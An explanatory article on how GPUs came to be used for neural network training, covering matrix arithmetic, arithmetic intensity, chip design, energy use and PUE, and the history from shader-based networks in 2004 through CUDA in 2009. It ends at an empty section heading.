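# Graphics processors in neural network training: how they came to be used, and what training runs cost in energy and cooling

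## What training computes, what a GPU is, and how power is measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that applies the same arithmetic to many data items at once. Engineers developed GPUs in the 1990s to draw video game images. Since the early 2010s, GPUs have also been the main hardware for training neural networks, the programs behind current language models, image generators and speech recognizers. The largest training sites hold more than a hundred thousand GPUs and use hundreds of megawatts of power.

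A neural network is a chain of simple calculations that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, the computer sends examples through the network, measures how wrong the results are, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a little that way. The whole training process, from start to finish, is called a training run. A run for a large language model repeats these steps many thousands of times over hundreds of billions of weights, and almost all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

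### One layer, forward and backward

A network consists of layers. In the plainest kind, the fully connected layer, every output depends on every input through a weight of its own: to get an output, multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and so four weights, and give it two training examples. Write each example as a row of a matrix A, and the weights as a matrix B with one column per output. The forward pass is then the product

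$$AB=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\7&3\end{pmatrix}=C$$

The 4 in the corner is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1. A simple function then usually acts on each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a step like this between layers, any stack of them would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Now suppose the right answers for the two examples were (3, 6) and (8, 1), and measure the error as half the sum of the squared differences, which here is 3. The derivative of that error with respect to each output is just the difference between the output and the right answer, so the backward pass starts from

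$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The chain rule of calculus turns G into the derivatives for the weights and for the inputs, and each takes one matrix product (the superscript T means that rows and columns swap places):

$$A^{T}G=\begin{pmatrix}-2&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad GB^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left is the weight gradient. Its 6 means that a tiny increase in the weight between input one and output two would raise the error by six times that amount, so training should lower that weight. Subtracting a tenth of the weight gradient from B gives new weights of 2.2, −0.6, 0.9 and 2.8, which lower the error on the same two examples from 3 to 1.125. Training passes the matrix on the right to the previous layer, whose outputs were this layer's inputs, and uses it there as G. It doesn't use that matrix to change this layer's weights.

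Real layers differ from this one mainly in size. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* gives the dimensions of the three products for a layer of any size. The batch size is the number of examples that pass through together:

| Product | Size of the result | Terms summed for each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | outputs × batch size | number of inputs |
| Input gradient | inputs × batch size | number of outputs |
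| Weight gradient | inputs × outputs | batch size |

All three products need the same amount of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one calculation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with fractions. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two, so each product takes 2 FLOP per weight and example. The forward pass therefore takes 2, the backward pass 4, and both together 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, derives from this a common rule for estimating the size of training runs: FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads. A model with 10 billion weights thus needs about 60 billion FLOP for every token of training text.

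The rule is approximate. Epoch AI points out that the first layer has no layer before it and can skip the input gradient, so its backward pass takes only as much computation as its forward pass. The rule also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the component of a Transformer (the usual design of language models) that compares tokens with one another. Those comparisons are matrix products too, but the computation they require grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, in a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, they take more computation than the rest of the model once the text exceeds around 64,000 tokens.

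The backward pass also needs A, the inputs from the forward pass, so the computer has to keep them in memory. In the textbook's example, a 64-layer model that processes 4 million tokens at a time would have to store about 84 terabytes of intermediate results. An A100, NVIDIA's data-center GPU of 2020, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. In practice, programmers keep only some of the results and recompute the rest, which adds to the 6 FLOP per weight.

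### Why the products run in parallel

Each entry of a matrix product can be computed independently of the others. The product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices has a million entries, each found by adding the results of 1,000 multiplications. A million processors could each compute one entry at the same time, without exchanging results.

GPUs divide the job more coarsely. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, the software cuts the result into rectangular tiles, often 256 by 128 entries, and assigns each tile to one of the chip's multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic units that make up a GPU. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the result fills exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor. Widening one matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 adds nine tiles, which the GPU processes in a second round while 99 multiprocessors sit idle.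 The calculation then takes about twice as long for half a percent more useful work. Model designers take this into account when they choose layer widths and batch sizes.

Some of the work has to happen in order. A layer cannot start before the previous one has finished, the backward pass follows the forward pass, and the next batch needs the updated weights. Older language networks, called recurrent networks, also had to process a text one token at a time. Transformers process all the tokens of a training text at once, which gives much larger matrices and suits a GPU far better.

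### Arithmetic intensity and batches

A fast calculation needs enough independent sums, but the numbers also have to get from memory to the arithmetic units, and on modern chips this is often slower than the arithmetic. Engineers compare the amount of arithmetic with the amount of memory traffic using a ratio called arithmetic intensity, which is the number of calculations done per number (or byte) read from or written to memory.

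Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion calculations but involves only 3 million numbers, 2 million to read and 1 million to write, or about 667 calculations per number. Multiplying one such matrix by a single vector of 1,000 numbers takes 2 million calculations, but the chip still has to read all 1 million weights in the matrix and does only about 2 calculations with each. Larger matrix products do more calculations per number, because doubling the sides of the matrices increases the calculations eightfold and the data only fourfold.

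A layer that handles one example at a time is in the position of the matrix and the single vector. Batching changes that. If 1,000 examples go through the layer together, their 1,000 vectors form a matrix, and the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 1,000 times. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and with two bytes per number, the figures are:

| Examples in the batch | Calculations | Numbers moved | Calculations per number | Calculations per byte |
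|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 1.002 million | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 million | 1.02 million | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 200 million | 1.2 million | 167 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 3 million | 667 | 333 |

Whether a given intensity is high enough depends on the chip. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works this out for the H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU from 2022. The H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to or from memory per second, is 3.35 trillion bytes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a break-even point of 298 calculations per byte. Below that point, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed. With a batch of one, the layer in the table could use at most a third of one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. With 100 examples it could use 28 percent, and with 1,000 its intensity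 is just above the break-even point.

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives similar figures for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, of 1 calculation per byte for a single example and 315 for a batch of 512. The guide also shows that the small steps between the matrix products do few calculations per byte. ReLU does only a quarter of a calculation per byte at any batch size, because the GPU reads each number from memory, makes one comparison and writes the result back. Such steps take up a larger share of the running time than of the FLOP.

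These ratios are upper limits on speed. They assume that a program moves each number only once, but real programs often load the same data several times. They also ignore the instructions that compute memory addresses. Even on large matrix products, an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85 percent of its advertised rate, according to How To Scale Your Model. A program's utilization is the share of the peak rate it achieves. Utilization is lower still for a whole training run, which includes small steps and traffic between chips.

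Language model training easily fills its batches, because every token counts as an example for this purpose. The textbook describes a batch of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each, spread over 128 GPUs. Each GPU then handles about 16,000 tokens, more than fifty times the break-even number. Writing a reply for one user makes much less efficient use of a GPU, because the model produces one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each. A chip that is excellent for training can therefore spend most of its time waiting for memory when it serves a single conversation.

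### Two ways to spend a chip's area

A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor of a computer, is built to run ordinary programs. These are long sequences of steps in which each depends on the last, with many branches ("if the password is correct, open the file"). Speeding them up requires finishing each step sooner, so CPU designers give much of the chip to circuits that predict which branch will come next, reorder instructions to avoid delays, and keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. The arithmetic units take up a modest part of the area.

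GPU designers assume that thousands of similar tasks are always ready, so they leave out most of the circuitry for guessing and reordering and use the space for arithmetic units. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming guide says that a GPU devotes more of its transistors to data processing, and fewer to caching and flow control, than a CPU does. A CPU runs a few tens of threads (sequences of instructions) in parallel, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly.

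Part of the saving comes from shared control. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data, so one control circuit can serve 32 arithmetic units. This works badly when threads in a group take different branches of the program. If half take one branch and half the other, the GPU has to run the two branches in turn, with half the units idle each time. Matrix multiplication has essentially no branches, so it is close to an ideal case.

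Data from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive. A CPU tries to avoid this delay with large caches. A GPU instead keeps many more threads on hand than it can run at once, and when one group has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another that is ready. This hides the delay completely if there is enough other work, but it doesn't help when no other group is ready. NVIDIA gives the extreme example of a program with a single thread, which leaves nearly the whole chip idle however high its arithmetic intensity.

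In 2008, when researchers were starting to take GPUs seriously for general computing, NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 280 gaming card had a peak rate of 933 billion FLOP per second. A fast four-core Intel CPU of the time reached 96 billion. The GPU's roughly tenfold advantage applies only to programs that can keep the whole GPU busy. A CPU would be much faster at running a word processor or an operating system. Servers for neural network training still contain CPUs, which prepare the data and start the programs on the GPUs.

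### From fixed circuits to shaders

Drawing images required the throughput design long before neural networks did. A game represents its world as triangles, and for every image, or frame, the GPU processes them in a series of stages called the graphics pipeline. It first calculates where each triangle's corners (vertices) lie on the screen. The standard method multiplies each corner's coordinates by a 4 by 4 matrix. The GPU then finds the pixels each triangle covers and calculates each pixel's color from the surface's material and the light. Finally, it combines the results, discarding anything hidden behind something else.

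Apart from that last stage, most of the work on each corner or pixel is independent of the work on the others. At 30 frames per second, the GPU has 33 milliseconds to draw each frame. The player won't notice whether a particular pixel takes one microsecond or a thousand, as long as all of them are finished in time.

Lecture slides from MIT (2022) estimate the load for a very simple scene on a 4K screen, which has about 8 million pixels. Because surfaces overlap, the GPU colors each pixel about five times per frame, or 2.4 billion pixel calculations per second at 60 frames per second. For each calculation, the program looks up the surface's color in a stored image (a texture), takes the dot product of the surface's orientation and the direction of the light, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies the result by the color. At four multiply-adds per pixel, this takes about 19 billion FLOP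 per second, and the slides estimate that a real game takes tens to hundreds of times more. Taking a sum of products and setting negative results to zero is very nearly how a neural network layer with ReLU computes each output. GPU makers also had to provide high memory bandwidth for the texture lookups, which neural networks later needed just as much.

At first, the chips had fixed circuits for each stage, and a game could only choose among built-in settings. *GeForce4*, a 2002 conference talk by NVIDIA engineers Montrym and Moreton, describes the company's first two GeForce generations as having about 25 million transistors, producing a billion pixels per second, and coloring each pixel by blending one or two textures. More pixels per second would not have made the pictures much richer. Game developers wanted effects that the chip's designers had not foreseen, such as their own models of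 skin or water, so they needed to supply the calculations themselves.

The GeForce 3, which NVIDIA introduced in February 2001, was the company's first GPU to let programmers write their own shaders, small programs that the GPU runs for each corner (vertex) or pixel of an image. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it had 57 million transistors, with four units for pixel shaders and one for vertex shaders. *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine* (2001), the paper on the new vertex unit, explains how the designers kept the hardware parallel although they no longer knew what it would compute. They restricted each program to working on a stream of independent vertices. The programmer writes instructions for one vertex, and the chip applies them to all the vertices, several at a time. Pixel shaders follow the same principle. They can read large shared tables such as textures but cannot change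 them, so one copy of the program cannot interfere with another.

NVIDIA notes that some stages of the pipeline were fully programmable by 2003. GPUs had also gained floating-point arithmetic for pixel colors, where earlier chips had used short whole numbers. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), all NVIDIA engineers or scientists, say the combination of programmability and floating-point speed attracted scientists to the hardware. GPUs could still be programmed only to draw pictures, so the scientists had to write their calculations as vertex and pixel shaders, store data as textures and read results back as colors. From 2004, some of them did this with neural networks.

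### Watts, watt-hours and heat

The same density of arithmetic units makes GPUs heavy users of electricity. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, and energy, in watt-hours, is the total used over a period. A 1,000-watt device that runs for ten hours uses 10,000 watt-hours, or 10 kilowatt-hours. Power determines how thick the cables must be and whether the local grid can support a site, while energy determines most of the electricity bill and the emissions. A chip that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer. If a 500-watt chip needs thirty hours for the job that the 1,000-watt device finishes in ten, it uses 15 kilowatt-hours.

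A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. It does no mechanical work, stores almost no energy, and sends out very little in its signals. Its transistors switch by moving small electric charges, and the resistance of the circuits turns the energy of that movement into heat. A cooling system for a GPU that draws 1,000 watts therefore has to remove about 1,000 watts of heat from an area about the size of a playing card.

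Manufacturers state a thermal design power for each chip, the sustained power that its power supply and cooling must handle. For NVIDIA's B200, a data-center GPU of the generation after the H100, the maximum is 1,200 watts. Actual consumption depends on the program, and a GPU draws less while its arithmetic units wait for data from memory. Multiplying the thermal design power by the hours of a training run therefore usually overestimates the energy the chips use, and it leaves out the energy used by the equipment around them, including cooling.

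Part of that remainder goes to the CPUs, memory, network equipment and often fans inside the servers. Their power and the GPUs' power make up the IT power, which is the power drawn by a data center's computing equipment. The rest goes to pumps, chillers and lighting outside the servers, and to losses in transformers and backup batteries. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the power reaches the computing equipment.

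In a training run on 1,000 B200s, the GPUs alone draw 1.2 megawatts at full load. If the rest of the computing equipment brings the IT power to 1.8 megawatts, the equipment uses 1,296 megawatt-hours over 30 days. At a site with a PUE of 1.3, the total is 2.34 megawatts, or 1,685 megawatt-hours over the same period. With a PUE of 1.52, the same calculations require 2.74 megawatts and 1,970 megawatt-hours.

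Both values are realistic. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 from its yearly survey of operators, while new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. The survey includes many older buildings, which raise the average, so the average is a poor guide to PUE at the sites where companies train large models.

PUE can also rise when a site uses less power to do the same computing, which matters when comparing cooling systems. This can happen because fans inside a server count as IT power, although they do no computing. If fans use 0.1 of the 1.8 megawatts in the example, and the operator removes them without adding cooling power elsewhere, the site's total falls from 2.34 to 2.24 megawatts, but its PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.32.

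## Neural networks run as graphics programs, 2004 to 2006

In 2004, programmers had to write a calculation as a drawing task to run it on a GPU. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, ran a small network this way to find text in images. They worked at Soongsil University in Seoul and used an ordinary gaming card, ATI's Radeon 9700 Pro. The idea was already a few years old. A Microsoft patent, *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2010), cites a neural network on graphics hardware from 1998.

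Oh and Jung's network classifies one pixel at a time. It takes grey values from an 11 by 11 window around the pixel, passes them through hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 30 nodes each, and produces a single number. If the number passes a threshold, the program marks the pixel as text. The program repeats this for every pixel in an image with the same weights, so there is always a large batch of inputs to process. Oh and Jung put the inputs for many pixels into the columns of a matrix X and a layer's weights into a matrix W, with one row per node, and had the GPU compute the product WX.

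### A matrix product drawn as a picture

Their method, which they took from a 2003 book chapter on graphics programming, goes like this:

1. The CPU copies W and X to the graphics card as two textures, with the numbers in the matrices in place of colors.
2. The program tells the GPU to draw one rectangle that covers the whole screen. The screen has a pixel for each entry of the result, with a row for every node and a column for every input.
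3. The vertex shader runs for the rectangle's four corners and gives each of them a row of W and a column of X. The upper-left corner gets the first row and the first column, the upper-right corner the first row and the last column, and so on.
4. The GPU works out the positions for all the pixels in between, just as it does when it stretches a texture over a surface. The pixel in row i and column j of the screen ends up with row i of W and column j of X.
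5. The pixel shader reads along that row and down that column, multiplies the numbers in pairs, adds up the products (this is the inner product of the two), and writes the sum as the pixel's color.

If W and X were the matrices A and B from the earlier forward-pass example, the GPU would draw a picture of four pixels and give the upper-left one the "color" 4.

Drawing a second full-screen rectangle adds a constant to each node's result and applies the sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The GPU saves this picture as a texture instead of displaying it, and the texture serves as X for the next layer. Long rows could take several rounds of drawing, because the cards of the time limited the number of instructions and texture reads in a shader.

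Oh and Jung's timings, presumably in seconds, were:

| | Creating textures | Matrix multiplication | Sigmoid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 0.469 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.530 |
| CPU | | | | 11.743 |

The GPU was 22 times faster, which Oh and Jung report as a 20-fold improvement. It spent 88 percent of its time creating the textures, before the network's arithmetic began.

These times are for running a trained network. Oh and Jung did no training on the GPU, so there was no backward pass and the weights never changed. They considered running the network to be the main computational load in image processing, which was reasonable for a program that has to examine every pixel of every picture.

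The size of the speedup also depends on the CPU program, and Oh and Jung don't identify the processor or the code they ran on it. In a master's thesis from the University of New Mexico, *Graphics Processing Unit Computation of Neural Networks*, Davis (2005) points out that they published no source code and no optimized CPU version for comparison. Davis wrote to them and got no reply.

For a fairer test, Davis used ATLAS, a free library that tunes its matrix routines to the CPU it runs on. Davis's first GPU program computed a separate inner product for each neuron and was about 20 percent slower than the CPU. After Davis merged each layer's inner products into one matrix operation, the GPU was faster than the CPU, provided it did enough calculations for each byte sent to the card.

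Davis also tried fuzzy ART, a type of network that cannot process inputs in batches because it can change its stored patterns after every input. Without batching, the better of the two graphics cards needed 17.8 seconds for a job that the CPU finished in 38 microseconds.

### Training on handwritten digits

Training a network is harder to express as drawing operations than running one, because the backward pass needs more kinds of operation and the weights keep changing. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a two-layer, fully connected network this way. Steinkraus and Simard were at Microsoft Research and wanted faster handwriting recognition, where training could take weeks for a single language. Buck had moved from Stanford to NVIDIA.

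They had considered other learning methods for the GPU, including decision trees and nearest-neighbor search, but dropped them because those methods read too much from memory for the arithmetic they do. Neural networks looked suitable as long as the weights stayed on the graphics card.

That condition came from the bus, the connection between the CPU and the card. It could carry 1 gigabyte per second to the card but much less in the other direction. In a patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning* (2005), the same three inventors explain that the return direction was slower because manufacturers designed graphics cards to send data to the screen, not back to the CPU.

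The CPU therefore loaded the shaders and the starting weights onto the card once. After that, it sent only training data, in batches of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and read back the weights at long intervals to check progress. It also shifted and rotated the images to create extra examples, which was easier to program on the CPU.

In a network with N hidden units (nodes in the hidden layer), the GPU does about 3N multiply-adds for each number that crosses the bus. Steinkraus and colleagues put the minimum needed to keep the GPU busy at about 300 hidden units. In a smaller network, the GPU finishes its work before the next images arrive. This is again the problem of low arithmetic intensity, but with the bus as the bottleneck instead of the memory.

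Training used about twenty different shaders, and the GPU ran all of them for every image. Some operations suited the hardware, such as transposing a matrix for the backward pass, where the shader only had to swap the two coordinates when it read from the texture. Inner products were harder because a shader could write only to its own pixel, and one popular GPU limited it to 96 instructions with no loops. That was too few to add up the 784 products that each hidden unit requires for a 28 by 28 image. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore had one shader multiply the numbers in pairs and further shaders add up the results in stages.

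They also updated the weights after every image, because they considered this the better way to train a handwriting recognizer. The groups of 1,000 reduced the overhead of transfers over the bus but did not speed up the arithmetic, because each layer still multiplied its weight matrix by one vector at a time. That operation is poorly suited to a chip with many arithmetic units.

The next table gives the speeds they measured, as multiples of the speed of their own basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. The Intel library is the Math Kernel Library, a collection of matrix routines that Intel optimized for its CPUs.

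| Hidden units | Task | Intel library on the CPU | NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra | ATI Radeon X800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Training | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 (unusable) |
| 200 | Running | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 600 | Training | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.9 (unusable) |
| 600 | Running | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | Training | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.0 (unusable) |
| 1,000 | Running | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the NVIDIA card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the basic program. It was 1.5 times as fast as Intel's library, which I think is the comparison that matters. With 600 units, the card and the library were about equally fast, and with 200 the library was much faster.

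The library was faster than the basic program because of the backward pass, where the basic program read the weights in an order that made poor use of the CPU's cache. Much of the factor of 3.3 therefore comes from this weakness in the CPU program.

The GPU also ran far below its peak speed. At 1,000 hidden units the basic program processed 89 images per second, so the NVIDIA card processed about 290. The network has roughly 794,000 weights, nearly all of them in its first layer, where training takes about 4 FLOP per weight for each image. That is about 1 billion FLOP per second, or 2 percent of the 53 billion that Davis lists as the peak for a GeForce 6800. Steinkraus and colleagues knew that their speeds were well below the advertised ones, but they could do little about it because neither manufacturer had published how its GPU's cache worked.

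ATI's card was the fastest in training, but the network it trained made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU. The card stored numbers in 24 bits, using 16 for the digits (the mantissa) and the rest for the sign and the scale. Training adds up many tiny changes, and this format was too coarse to record some of them. The next number the card can store above 1 is about 1.000015, so if a weight is 1 and an update should raise it by 0.000005, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates in a row would leave the weight unchanged. The NVIDIA card used 32-bit numbers, whose steps near 1 are 128 times finer, and it trained as accurately as the CPU.

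Twenty-four bits were enough to run a trained network, and the ATI card gave the same answers as the CPU. Steinkraus and colleagues acknowledge that their overall claim, a more than threefold speedup in both training and running, therefore requires two different cards.

### Letting games pay for the hardware

A speedup of 1.5 over good CPU code hardly justified rewriting a program as twenty shaders. Steinkraus and colleagues also made an economic argument, and it has held up better than their measurements.

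They wrote that building special hardware for machine learning "most often ends up in disaster." Such hardware was expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. Its software could run only a few algorithms, in a language few people knew, and other researchers could not check the results without buying the same machine. One of the three had been through several of these projects, with analog chips, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and parallel computers.

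A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and millions of people bought one for other reasons. That income paid for a faster generation every year or two, which would still run shaders written for the previous one. Steinkraus and colleagues had seen their program double in speed between the last two generations of cards. Because GPUs were improving faster than CPUs, they expected the gap to widen without further effort from them. Oh and Jung had argued more modestly that an FPGA could also run a network in real time but would cost more than a GPU and take extra design work.

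The promise that old code would keep working was a little optimistic, since Steinkraus and colleagues had to use one version of the shader language for ATI's card and another for NVIDIA's. The argument also depends on games bringing in far more money than machine learning, which nobody had reason to doubt in 2005. Without that difference in revenue, a chip made for games could not outpace one designed for neural networks.

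### Too little data from the cache

Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004), in *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, were surprised to find that even nearly optimal GPU programs used at most 19 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity, while well-tuned code on a Pentium 4 used 65 percent of that chip's capacity. Multiplying one large matrix by another should have shown GPUs at their best, since it avoids the two handicaps of the Microsoft program, the bus and the single-image updates.

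Davis lists a peak of 12 billion FLOP per second for a 3 GHz Pentium 4 and 64 billion for ATI's Radeon X800. At those rates, 65 percent of the CPU's capacity is about 8 billion and 19 percent of the GPU's is about 12 billion, so the GPU would be 1.5 times as fast despite using a smaller share of its capacity. The gap between 1.5 and 22 suggests that Oh and Jung had compared their card with a slow CPU program.

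The low figure came from how shaders fetched data. Two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices contain 2 million numbers, but if each pixel of the result reads its row and column separately, a million pixels fetch 2,000 numbers each, or 2 billion in total. Nearly all of these are repeats, because all the pixels in one row of the result use the same row of the first matrix. A cache on the GPU could catch many of the repeats before they reached the main memory, but every multiply-add still needed two numbers from the cache, which could not deliver them fast enough. Fatahalian and colleagues found that, with both chips working from their closest caches, the GPU could do more arithmetic per clock cycle than the CPU but fetch less data.

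These GPUs gained little from the high arithmetic intensity of large matrix products, because a shader working on one pixel could not share the data it fetched with shaders working on other pixels.

Fatahalian and colleagues concluded that GPUs needed much faster access to cached data, and that without it any calculation that reused its inputs heavily would perform poorly. A program can also reduce the amount of data it fetches. If it computes an 8 by 8 block of the result at once, it needs 16 numbers for every 64 multiply-adds, or a quarter of a number for each instead of two. But it must keep 64 running sums and write out 64 results at the end, more than a shader could write in 2004. NVIDIA later addressed the data-access problem with shared memory, a small store on the chip that a group of threads can fill together and read many times.

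### Convolution as a matrix product

The best character recognizers of the time were convolutional rather than fully connected networks, and most of the arithmetic in a convolutional network does not look like a matrix product. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Because the same weights apply everywhere, the layer can recognize a stroke wherever it appears.

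Convolutional layers have few weights but need a lot of computing. OpenGenus' *high performance cnn for document processing*, a summary of the research described below, mentions a digit recognizer whose convolutional layers held 6,430 of its 133,780 weights, less than 5 percent. The straightforward program is slow because kernels are small, typically 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, so its innermost loop runs for only a few steps before it has to start again. It also reads the image partly by column, although the computer stores it by row.

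Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, solved this by rearranging the image first, a step they called unrolling. Take a 3 by 3 image and two kernels of 2 by 2 weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad K_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A kernel fits onto the image in four positions. In the upper-left position it covers the pixels 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the first kernel gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. To unroll the image, the program writes the four pixels of each position as a row of a new matrix. It writes each kernel as a column. One matrix product then gives every result for both kernels:

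$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&1\\2&0&1&3\\0&1&2&1\\1&3&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\7&1\\5&3\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column, arranged as a square again, is the first kernel's output image, with 2 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 4 in the lower row. The right column is the second kernel's output.

Unrolling duplicates some pixels, so the image's nine numbers become sixteen in the matrix, with the center pixel appearing four times. Simard, Steinkraus and Chellapilla (2009) explain in *Unfolded convolution for fast feature extraction*, a patent that Microsoft had applied for in 2005, that the program copies the pixels only once, however many kernels there are. In a layer with 50 kernels, the copying therefore adds little to the total work. If the layer has several input images, the program joins their pixels into longer rows. Three inputs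 and 2 by 2 kernels give rows of 12 numbers, so the innermost loop runs for 12 steps instead of two.

In training, the forward pass, the weight gradient and the input gradient become the same three matrix products as in a fully connected layer, with the unrolled image as the input. The input gradient has a separate entry for every copy of a pixel, so the program also has to add up the entries for each pixel before it passes the result to the previous layer. In the example, suppose that the error rises by one for each unit of increase in any output of the first kernel, and does not depend on the outputs of the second. The four copies of the center pixel then have gradients of 1, 2, 0 and 1, one for each weight in the first kernel that multiplies the pixel, which add up to 4. The pixel in the upper-left corner has only one copy, with a gradient of 1.

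Chellapilla and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and, according to OpenGenus, a set of 94 Latin characters. Unrolling made the CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times faster when it used BLAS, a standard set of matrix routines with fast versions supplied by processor makers and others. The speedup depended on these fast routines, and OpenGenus reports no gain without BLAS.

The GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original CPU program. Like the earlier Microsoft program, it consisted of pixel shaders and had trouble with sums. Each pass added up groups of about ten neighboring numbers, so a sum of 1,000 numbers took three passes. Judging by the two ranges of speedups, the GPU was only about a third faster than a CPU with unrolling and BLAS. Most of the improvement came from the new arrangement of the data, which didn't require a graphics card.

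Unrolling convolutions into matrix products remained in use after neural networks were no longer written as shaders. Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft*, a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, describe unrolling as a popular method and credit it to Chellapilla and colleagues. Warden (2015), in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reproduces a breakdown of the running time of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, in which layers that ran as matrix products, including the convolutional ones, took 95 percent of the time on a GPU and 89 percent on a CPU.

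Unrolling can use a lot of memory because a 3 by 3 kernel needs up to nine copies of each pixel. NVIDIA's newer GPUs avoid this by assembling the rows during the calculation, without storing the full matrix. For a 3 by 3 kernel and 128 input images, each output is an inner product of two lists of 1,152 numbers.

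## CUDA and Stanford's deep belief networks, 2009

In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs. Programmers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2009, a group at Stanford University used CUDA to train deep belief networks more than ten times as large as earlier ones.

CUDA's forerunner was Brook, an extension of the C programming language that Ian Buck worked on at Stanford before moving to NVIDIA. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes how the programmer wrote C with a few additions for parallel data, while Brook's compiler and support software handled the graphics hardware. On five test applications, Brook programs ran about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times as fast as CPU versions.

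Brook made GPU programs easier to write, but they still ran on chips designed for shaders. In streaming languages like Brook, one thread could not depend on another's work, according to ACM Queue's *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, so threads could not share the data they fetched. For CUDA, NVIDIA changed the chips as well as the language.

### C functions and thread blocks

A CUDA programmer writes a C function for a single thread and states how many threads should run it. ACM Queue's first example multiplies each number in a list x by a constant a and adds the result to the matching number in a list y. On a CPU, a loop goes through the n positions one after another. In CUDA, each position gets its own thread and the loop disappears:

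```
int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
if (i < n) y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
```

The first line computes which position the thread handles. With 256 threads per block, thread 5 of block 3 gets position 3 × 256 + 5 = 773. Lists of 10,000 numbers need 40 blocks, and the condition in the second line keeps the last 240 threads from going past the end of the lists.

A block is a group of up to 512 threads that runs on one multiprocessor. Its threads can exchange data through shared memory, a fast store of 16 kilobytes on each multiprocessor. They can also wait for one another at a barrier, a point in the program that no thread may pass until all threads in the block reach it.

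Blocks have no direct way to communicate, so the GPU can run them in any order and as many at a time as it has room for. The same compiled program works on a card with 8 multiprocessors or 30, and finishes sooner on the larger one. NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming Guide Version 2.0* (2008) advises programmers to use about 1,000 blocks for a program to scale across several generations of cards.

Games still paid for the hardware. Nickolls (2008) said in a Stanford talk, *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, that NVIDIA was shipping a million CUDA-capable GPUs a week and had shipped more than 50 million in total. There were only tens of thousands of CUDA developers, so nearly all of these GPUs went to people who didn't program in CUDA.

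### A matrix product in tiles

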